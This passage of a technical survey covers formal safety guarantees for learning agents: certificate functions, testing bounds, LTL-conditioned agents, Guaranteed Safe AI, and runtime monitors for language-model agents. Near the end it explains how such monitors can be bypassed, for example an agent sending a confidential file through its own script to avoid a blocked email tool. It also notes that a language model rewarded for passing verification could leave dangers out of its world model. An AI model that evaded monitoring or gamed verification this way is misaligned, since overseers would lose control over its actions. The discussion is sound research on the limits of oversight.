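This check takes a lot of computation when the required success probability is high. V has to rise from at most 1 in the initial states to λ in the unsafe ones, so it must be steep somewhere. For a success probability of 0.9999, λ is 10,000. If the closest initial and unsafe states are 0.5 apart, L_V is at least about 20,000, and the grid has to be correspondingly fine.

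Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2, so in this example the network's Lipschitz constant can be as low as about 18. In one of their examples, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. They also tighten the upper bounds used in place of a network's exact Lipschitz constant, which is intractable to compute. For a small network with two layers of weights, the standard method gives a bound of 10 and theirs gives 4. With both improvements, they verified reach-avoid specifications with success probabilities of up to 99.9999%.

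### Nine rooms

Neural certificates for longer tasks started with the 2023 experiments by Žikelić and colleagues. A point moves through a square of nine rooms, with random noise at every step, and has to get from one corner room to the opposite one without touching a wall. The state is the point's two position coordinates. When they trained a single policy for the whole route, the point occasionally hit a wall and the verifier found no certificate.

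They then split the task into moves between the centres of rooms and trained a separate policy and certificate for each move, with a time limit of four hours. The nine moves they could verify had certified success probabilities between 57.7% and 75.1%. The best complete route used three of these moves, with probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to a certified probability of about 33%. In the runs they plotted, the combined policy never touched a wall, so the real probability of success is probably far higher.

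Multiplying is valid here because each certificate covers every starting position in a region, and the target region of one move is the starting region of the next. The latent models that Delgrange and colleagues trained for rooms don't have this property because their guarantees hold only on average over entry positions.

Žikelić and colleagues also tightened the bound. If the expected value of V after each step is at most q times its current value, for a fixed q < 1, and the system needs at least N steps to reach an unsafe state, the failure probability is at most q^N/λ instead of 1/λ. For λ = 100 and values typical of the nine rooms, this raises the certified probability from 0.99 to about 0.9986. Their method covers sequences of reach-avoid tasks and choices between them, but not all of LTL.

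Later work covers more types of system and task. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) learns certificates and controllers together for continuous-time systems. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) lets the certificate change over time and covers both finite and infinite horizons. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) handles impacts with random outcomes. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how much of a guarantee still holds when the system changes. Because the decrease condition concerns one state at a time, a change in one area leaves the checks elsewhere intact.

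The grid method requires known equations of motion and a known noise distribution. It also requires a state with few variables, because the size of the grid grows exponentially with their number, as it does for interval models. Tighter Lipschitz constants reduce the number of points needed per variable, but the growth remains exponential.

### Replacing the dynamics by data

A certificate can still work when the dynamics are uncertain if the model's error is bounded in every state. Suppose the model's distribution over next states is always within total variation distance e of the real one. If we cap V at λ, its average over the real next states is at most eλ higher than the model predicts, so the designer adds eλ to the margin. For the delivery robot, e is 0.001, and the model without crashes gives the condition 0.99 + 0.001λ < 1. So λ must be below 10, and the certified probability is just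 under 0.9, slightly less than the true 0.909. But a latent model's transition loss is an average, so it does not bound the error in every state.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, assume known dynamics but learn about the noise from samples. They look for a robust invariant set, a safe region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. They prove that if the safe region contains no such set, the probability of staying safe forever is 0 from every state. Otherwise, their method has two steps:

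1. Compute a robust invariant set from the dynamics and the range of the noise. From inside it, the system stays safe forever with certainty.
2. Use noise samples to find a function that rises by a fixed factor per step on the way to this set, with probability at least 1 − ε each time. The number of steps needed is then at most some K, so the system stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)^K.

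In one two-dimensional example, the invariant set covers 10% of the safe region, and the second step extends the certified area to 87%. From one state, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 0.94. The method in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026), which has no invariant set, certifies a safety probability of only 0.97^H over H steps, or about 0.05 over 100 steps. Wu and colleagues tested nine systems with polynomial dynamics and up to six state variables, using convex optimisation instead of a grid.

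This does not contradict the theorem that G ¬crash is not PAC-learnable. The dynamics and the range of the noise determine which transitions are possible, and an agent cannot learn this from a fixed number of samples.

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, do not assume that the dynamics are known. They fix a policy in a finite environment and ask whether an algorithm can learn a certificate that the policy reaches a target with probability 1. Without further information, no fixed number of samples is enough to learn a certificate or to check a given one, again because a transition may be too rare to appear in the data.

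If the agent knows p_min, it can learn a model and use the expected number of steps to the target as V, since this number falls by exactly 1 per step on average. The certificate remains valid in the real environment if the model's total error, summed over all transitions, is below 1/B, where B is the largest value of V. In one environment with 100 states, B is 10,667, so the total error would have to be below 0.0001. The certificate was still valid there with an error of 0.01. Certificates were valid in all seven test environments, although the error condition held in only four. But Akshay and colleagues could confirm that the certificates were valid only because they knew the true probabilities.

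For this specification, the agent sometimes does not need p_min. If the finite set of states is known and the agent has observed a path to the target from each of them under its policy, it is certain to reach the target eventually, whatever the transition probabilities are. However, the time needed to observe those paths cannot be predicted. For ¬crash U goal, observed paths prove much less, because an unseen transition to a crash may still exist.

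### Certificates from trajectories alone

In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) train a neural certificate on complete trajectories, without using a model or p_min, and bound the probability that a new trajectory violates the certificate's conditions. The bound depends on how many of the training trajectories determined the trained network. If training on a small subset would give exactly the same network, the remaining trajectories act much like test data.

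The bound does not depend on the number of state variables. With 1,000 trajectories, Rickard and colleagues certified a system with eight variables at a risk of at most 1.9%. An older method that combines samples with Lipschitz constants needed 257,149 samples for a motor with two variables, and 10¹⁹ samples gave no useful confidence for a system with four. But the older method is meant to prove a stronger result, that every trajectory is safe. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a related approach that proves this for unknown systems by sampling on a grid.

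Rickard and colleagues also compared their certificates with counting violations on the same 1,000 trajectories. The confidence is 99.999% in every row. The first three rows are for a system that never violates its specification, and the last is for one that sometimes does.

| Specification | Risk bound, certificate | Time | Risk bound, counting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 0.026 | 4.4 hours | 0.011 | 3 seconds |
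| Stay safe | 0.044 | 2.1 hours | 0.011 | 6 seconds |
| Reach a target and stay safe | 0.035 | 4.1 hours | 0.011 | 6 seconds |
| Stay safe, partly unsafe system | 0.387 | 9 hours | 0.038 | 4 seconds |

In the last row, the measured failure rate was 0.013. Counting gives a better bound than the learned certificate in every row, so the certificate is the weaker guarantee, though it may help an engineer design a controller. Both methods need a finite horizon and new trajectories from the same distribution.

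*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives lower bounds on the success probability in a form that an agent can learn in an unknown environment. However, a learned approximation of such a bound may exceed the true probability unless it is checked in every state.

### What each method needs

| | Testing | Certificate function | Latent-model bound |
|---|---|---|---|
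| Knowledge of the environment | that test episodes resemble those in use | dynamics and noise, or an error bound for every state | that it is ergodic, and how quickly it mixes |
| True labels | for each test episode | as regions of the state space | for every state |
| Data | 2,995 clean episodes for 0.1% at 95% confidence | none if the dynamics are known | about 2.2 million nearly independent steps to measure the loss to within 0.001 |
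| Time horizon | one episode | unlimited | limited by the discount factor |
| Starting states covered | the average one | all of them | the average visited state |
| Number of state variables | any | few | any |

For a fixed policy with a deadline, testing gives a stronger guarantee from less data than a latent model does. Testing for 2,995 episodes of 200 steps each, or about 600,000 steps, bounds the undiscounted failure probability at 0.1%. Measuring the latent model's transition loss takes more than three times as many steps and gives a much looser bound.

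If recorded test episodes include the true labels, the designer can check many formulas on them without running the robot again, as a model checker can on a latent model. Dividing δ among 100 formulas raises the number of clean episodes required from 2,995 to only about 7,600. A new policy, however, produces trajectories that nobody has recorded. A latent model can predict how that policy will behave before it runs, although the theorem from *Deep SPI* covers the prediction only for very small policy changes.

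## How far do these guarantees reach towards general-purpose agents?

The 2,995 clean test episodes bound the failure rate of one fixed policy. An agent that takes instructions has, in effect, a different policy for each instruction, so episodes recorded under one instruction provide little evidence about its behavior under another. To bound the failure rate at 0.1% for each of 10,000 formulas, with 95% confidence that all the bounds hold at once, a designer needs about 12,200 clean episodes per formula, or 122 million in total.

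The designer could instead draw a formula at random for every test episode. Then 2,995 episodes without a failure are enough, but the bound holds only on average over formulas. An agent that always fails on ten of the 10,000 formulas can still meet the bound, so it doesn't protect a user who needs one of those ten. A measured transition loss has the same weakness, since each formula can lead the agent to different states.

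### Agents that take any formula as input

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, train a single agent to follow LTL formulas it has never seen.

1. In each training episode, the agent gets a random sequence of subgoals. Each subgoal lists combinations of labels to reach and combinations to avoid. The agent earns 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for hitting anything on the current avoid list.
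2. When a user supplies a formula, a program translates it into an automaton and finds the routes to a cycle that contains an accepting state. Each route becomes a sequence of subgoals.
3. A value network estimates how well the agent would do on each sequence from its current state. The agent follows the best one until the automaton changes state, and then chooses again.

The method also handles tasks that never end, such as G F blue ∧ G F green, which requires a robot to keep returning to two zones. On 16 complex formulas that an agent can complete in finite time, its average success rates ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, compared with 0.07 to 1.00 for an older agent that reads the formula's syntax tree.

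Lists of label combinations get long when many labels can be true at once. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) replaces these lists with short Boolean formulas. For example, with four labels a, b, c and d, "a and not c" stands for four combinations. Its agent, StructLTL, also looks ahead to later subgoals, whereas the agent in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) works only on the next one. The table shows the range of average success rates in each group of tasks.

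| Tasks | DeepLTL | One subgoal at a time | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured zones | 0.85–0.96 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Coloured zones, look-ahead needed | 0.78–0.89 | 0.49–0.65 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Warehouse, simpler formulas | 0.88–0.99 | 0.80–0.99 | 0.80–0.99 |
| Warehouse, complex formulas | 0.52–0.67 | 0.06–0.78 | 0.84–0.97 |
| Warehouse, longer conjunctions than in training | 0.04–0.78 | 0.45–0.77 | 0.77–0.97 |

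In the look-ahead tasks, all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one, so an agent that ignores later subgoals can make its task impossible. In the warehouse, the one-subgoal agent had to work without a hand-designed simplification of its observations. In the last row, which is the closest to general use, agents that had trained on conjunctions of at most two labels faced conjunctions of three. DeepLTL succeeded in only 4% to 12% of episodes on three of these six tasks.

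All these agents receive the true labels. Each figure averages ten trained agents with 512 episodes each, so it describes a training method better than it describes any one agent. Even if one agent had satisfied a task's formula in all 512 episodes, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that it fails on that formula less than about 0.6% of the time.

### What the theorems about these agents cover

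Jackermeier and Abate do state a bound on the satisfaction probability. It applies to a reward scheme called eventual discounting, which discounts only at visits to accepting states and not at the steps in between. The policy with the highest reward then falls short of the best achievable satisfaction probability by at most

2 · log(1/γ) · O,

averaged over formulas. O is the largest number of accepting visits that any policy makes, on average, in runs that fail the formula. For F goal, a failed run never visits an accepting state, so O = 0 and the best-rewarded policy is optimal. For G ¬crash, every step before the crash counts as an accepting visit. If some policy crashes with probability 0.001 per step, O is at least about 1,000, and at γ = 0.99 the bound is about 20.

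Jackermeier and Abate do not use eventual discounting to train their agent, because it gives no credit for finishing quickly. They discount every step instead, and note that the resulting optimal policy may not have the highest probability of satisfying the specification. Even with eventual discounting, the theorem applies to a policy that maximises the reward exactly, and nobody has shown that the trained network does this, so its high success rates are experimental results without a guarantee.

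LOTUS, the method of Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, has theorems based on a bisimulation distance between formulas. Two formulas are close if they lead to similar rewards and leave similar tasks still to do. An encoder turns each formula into a vector, and training pushes the distances between vectors towards the distances between formulas. If the encoder groups formulas that lie within ε of one another, the optimal value of a formula and that of its group differ by at most

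2(ε + E) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)),

where E is the encoder's largest error over all pairs of formulas and c is a weight between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.5, this multiplies the errors by 400, and nobody has measured E.

The theorems also assume that the policy keeps improving and converges to the optimum. Training a neural network by gradient descent does not ensure convergence, and an agent can't confirm it from its own data, as the pair of environments with a rare transition showed. Even if the policy did converge, it would be optimal only for discounted reward. The values in the theorem belong to a small MDP whose states are formulas, so the bound does not cover what the robot does in its environment. LOTUS only accepts formulas that a finite run can satisfy, which excludes G ¬crash.

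In robot-hand tasks such as opening a toilet lid or a tap, LOTUS succeeded 76% to 92% of the time with objects from training and 34% to 79% with new ones. It beat the other encoders in nearly every comparison. But Zhang and colleagues also measured an average return of −0.075 for DeepLTL on avoidance tasks in a modified letter grid, while Jackermeier and Abate had reported success rates of at least 0.97 on complex formulas in the original grid. The tasks differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap. The training set-up seems to matter a great deal, so a published success rate is weak evidence of how well an agent will perform when someone else trains it with the same method.

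### Specifications that a program refines

A formula can be correct and still give an agent too little guidance. AutoSpec, by Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, rewrites such formulas automatically. It represents the specification as a graph in which each edge is a reach-avoid task. If the agent's success rate on an edge stays below a threshold, AutoSpec uses recorded runs to change the graph in one of four ways:

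- It shrinks the target to the part that the agent has reached, or forbids more of the area where runs failed.
- It adds a waypoint in the middle of successful runs.
- It drops starting positions from which the agent tends to fail.
- It adds a detour through another node of the graph.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every trajectory that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. Any lower bound on the probability of satisfying the refined specification therefore also holds for the original, however badly the program chose its changes. This is useful because no person has checked the refined specification.

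In an environment with 100 rooms, AutoSpec's refinement raised the estimated satisfaction probability from near 0% to about 60%. With a different learning algorithm, it brought no improvement because the agent never completed some of the edges, which left AutoSpec without successful runs to learn from. The estimates multiply the success rates of the edges, which is accurate only if the test runs on each edge start where the agent finishes the previous one.

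When a language model translates a plain instruction into a formula, no one can prove the translation correct, because the instruction has no formal meaning to compare the formula with. *ConformalNL2LTL* uses conformal prediction to limit the share of wrong translations. If at most 5% of translations are wrong and the agent violates its formula in 0.1% of runs, the designer can guarantee only that the agent does what the user meant in at least 94.9% of cases, on average over instructions like those used for calibration.

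### Foundation world models

If the environment changes as well as the task, the latent model and its certificate both go out of date. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes running a verifier throughout training. The agent would learn a latent model reusable across tasks, and the verifier would check whether the policy meets the specification in the model and whether the model is accurate enough in the states the policy reaches. If either check failed, the verifier could reject a policy update or send the agent to collect more data.

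For example, a delivery robot may discover a shortcut it has rarely used. The model may predict that the shortcut is safe despite having no data about the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data.

For situations that no model covers, Delgrange proposes adding a language model. It would write a small program describing how the new surroundings seem to work, in the input language of a model checker such as PRISM. The model checker would test the program and return counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program. The robot would then act on the result, gather new observations and repeat the process.

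This is a research agenda without experiments. The table separates the parts that exist from those that someone still has to build.

| Part | Available | Still to build |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards from specifications | Translations from LTL, and discounted logics that are PAC-learnable | Compact versions that an agent can learn together with its latent model |
| Verification during learning | Shields, certificate functions, a theorem on safe policy improvement | A verifier that steers a deep learning agent in a large, changing environment |
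| Error certificates | Bounds for one policy and a fixed data distribution | Local error estimates that stay valid as data arrive |
| Models written as programs | Program generation by language models | A stable loop with a model checker that works after a few interactions |

In an interview for Robohub's *#AAMAS2026 blue sky award winner* (2026), Delgrange similarly said that pieces of the loop exist, but that building an efficient agent that keeps them all calibrated while it learns is still a research challenge.

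Renewing certificates often would take a lot of data. Suppose the designer wants a new certificate every day for a year, with the transition loss measured to within 0.001 and 95% confidence in all 365 certificates together. By the lemma of Delgrange and colleagues, each certificate needs about 5.1 million steps, even if the steps are independent. A single robot taking one step per second would need about 60 days to collect them. Daily renewal would therefore require much tighter statistical bounds, or many robots that share data.

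A deeper difficulty with the language model loop is that a model checker can compare the program only with the specification, not with the warehouse. A program that leaves out the forklift passes the check, just as the patrol robot's latent model without crashes does. Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model for programs that pass verification, but this would encourage it to leave out dangers unless the reward depends at least as strongly on how well the program predicts new observations. Even those observations contain few forklifts, for the same reason that the first model missed them.

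### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends this way of thinking to AI systems in general. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic. All the methods described so far fit this framework to some degree, although plain testing uses no world model.

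The main objection to guarantees "relative to the world model" is that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough. A system that makes one decision per second takes about 31.5 million steps in a year. For the bound Hε to guarantee that the model's error changes the probability of a disaster by at most 0.001 over that year, the per-step error must be below about 3 · 10⁻¹¹. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that unmodelled events are no more likely than this at each step, the system would have to run for about 3,000 years without one.

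An inaccurate model can still support a guarantee if it is conservative. Like the water-tank shield, it can use ranges instead of exact values and allow for more than will ever happen. The guarantee then depends on someone knowing that the ranges are wide enough. Widening every range to be safe eventually leaves no policy that the verifier can approve.

A better reply, in my view of the evidence above, is to restrict the claim to systems that people have designed.

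A computer program's code determines which transitions are possible, so a model of the program can be close to exact. Models of chemical plants and power grids can also be accurate, though less so, because engineers know the components and their tolerances. For an assistant that talks to millions of people, no one has a model of how they will act on its answers.

The other major objection is that harm is hard to specify. LTL hardly helps, because "never harm anyone" is simply G ¬harm, and the whole difficulty lies in the labelling function, which would have to recognise harm that is indirect, delayed or disputed. Defenders can answer that a specification can instead require something stricter that is easy to check, for example that a robot never moves faster than walking pace within two metres of a person. The proof then covers the speed limit, and ordinary engineering evidence has to show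 that the limit keeps people safe. This works for dangers that people can list in advance, but for an agent with open-ended tasks the list would never be complete, and the proof would not cover the missing dangers.

The largest public attempt to build such tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical "cyber and cyber-physical systems". This aim corresponds to the restricted claim, which is about designed systems. The only call for funding open in September 2026 was for cybersecurity.

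Its theory teams are defining a common language for world models, probabilistic specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. ARIA lists some of their projects as closed, including one on the core representation and one on learning theory. Others are still active, including SAINT, which works on the formal certification of AI agents and helped fund DeepLTL, and a project on certificate functions for temporal logic. The programme plans to verify AI systems against these models and specifications once the language exists.

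### Language-model agents under temporal rules

A language-model agent receives a task in plain language and carries it out by calling tools or moving a robot. Its policy network is far too large for the certificate methods, but a monitor can still check its actions. Most monitors are reactive. AgentSpec and GuardAgent, for example, compare actions with rules such as a ban on opening sensitive records. Reactive monitoring is of little use for keeping a car from colliding, because the car may be unable to stop by the time a collision is imminent.

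Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, an approach first called Pro2Guard, try to predict violations earlier.

1. Experts choose a list of yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". The answers at any moment form an abstract state, and the experts mark some of these states as unsafe.
2. A program counts the transitions between abstract states in recorded runs and turns them into a Markov chain. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned it on next in 31 of them, so that transition gets a probability of about 0.17.
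3. The program adds a small constant to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible, so that none has probability zero merely because the data lack it.
4. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up its abstract state and computes the probability of G ¬unsafe from there. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor prompts the language model again or stops the agent.

In simulated driving, the monitor's longest warning came 15.84 seconds before a violation at a threshold that raised no false alarms, and 38.66 seconds before at stricter thresholds. With household agents, prompting the agent again cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent under the strictest setting cut unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished. The checks took less than 50 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 milliseconds for driving.

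The predictions assume that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recorded runs. Wang, Wei and colleagues provide a PAC analysis of how many runs the chain needs, but it applies only to the process that produced those runs. A new version of the language model, a different prompt or an unfamiliar kind of task can change every probability in the chain. The monitor's interventions also change the agent's behaviour, so if the monitor issues a new prompt, the estimate still describes an agent without that intervention.

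The abstract states can also merge different situations. One motivating rule is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the list of facts does not record how long the agent has been away, the chain predicts the same risk after one minute as after nine. The latent model of the ten-cell corridor had a similar problem, because it did not capture how far the robot had come.

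The constant in step 3 affects the estimated probability of rare dangers. Suppose a state with 184 recorded visits has four possible successors, one of which never occurred. A constant of 1 gives that transition a probability of 0.5%, and a constant of 0.01 gives it 0.005%. The data don't show which is closer to the truth. The constant also gives every possible transition to an unsafe state a positive probability, so the chance of staying safe forever is zero unless the task can end in a safe final state.

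Rules about the agent's tool calls need none of these predictions. Suppose an agent may not send an email after opening a confidential file until a person has approved it:

G (open → ¬(¬approve U send)).

The software that executes the calls detects each one as it happens, so the labels are correct, and it can block a forbidden call. As long as the agent has no other way to send email, the rule holds for any language model, any prompt and any length of time. But the guarantee covers only the calls that the software can recognise. If the agent may also run its own scripts, one of them could send the file over the network without calling the email tool.
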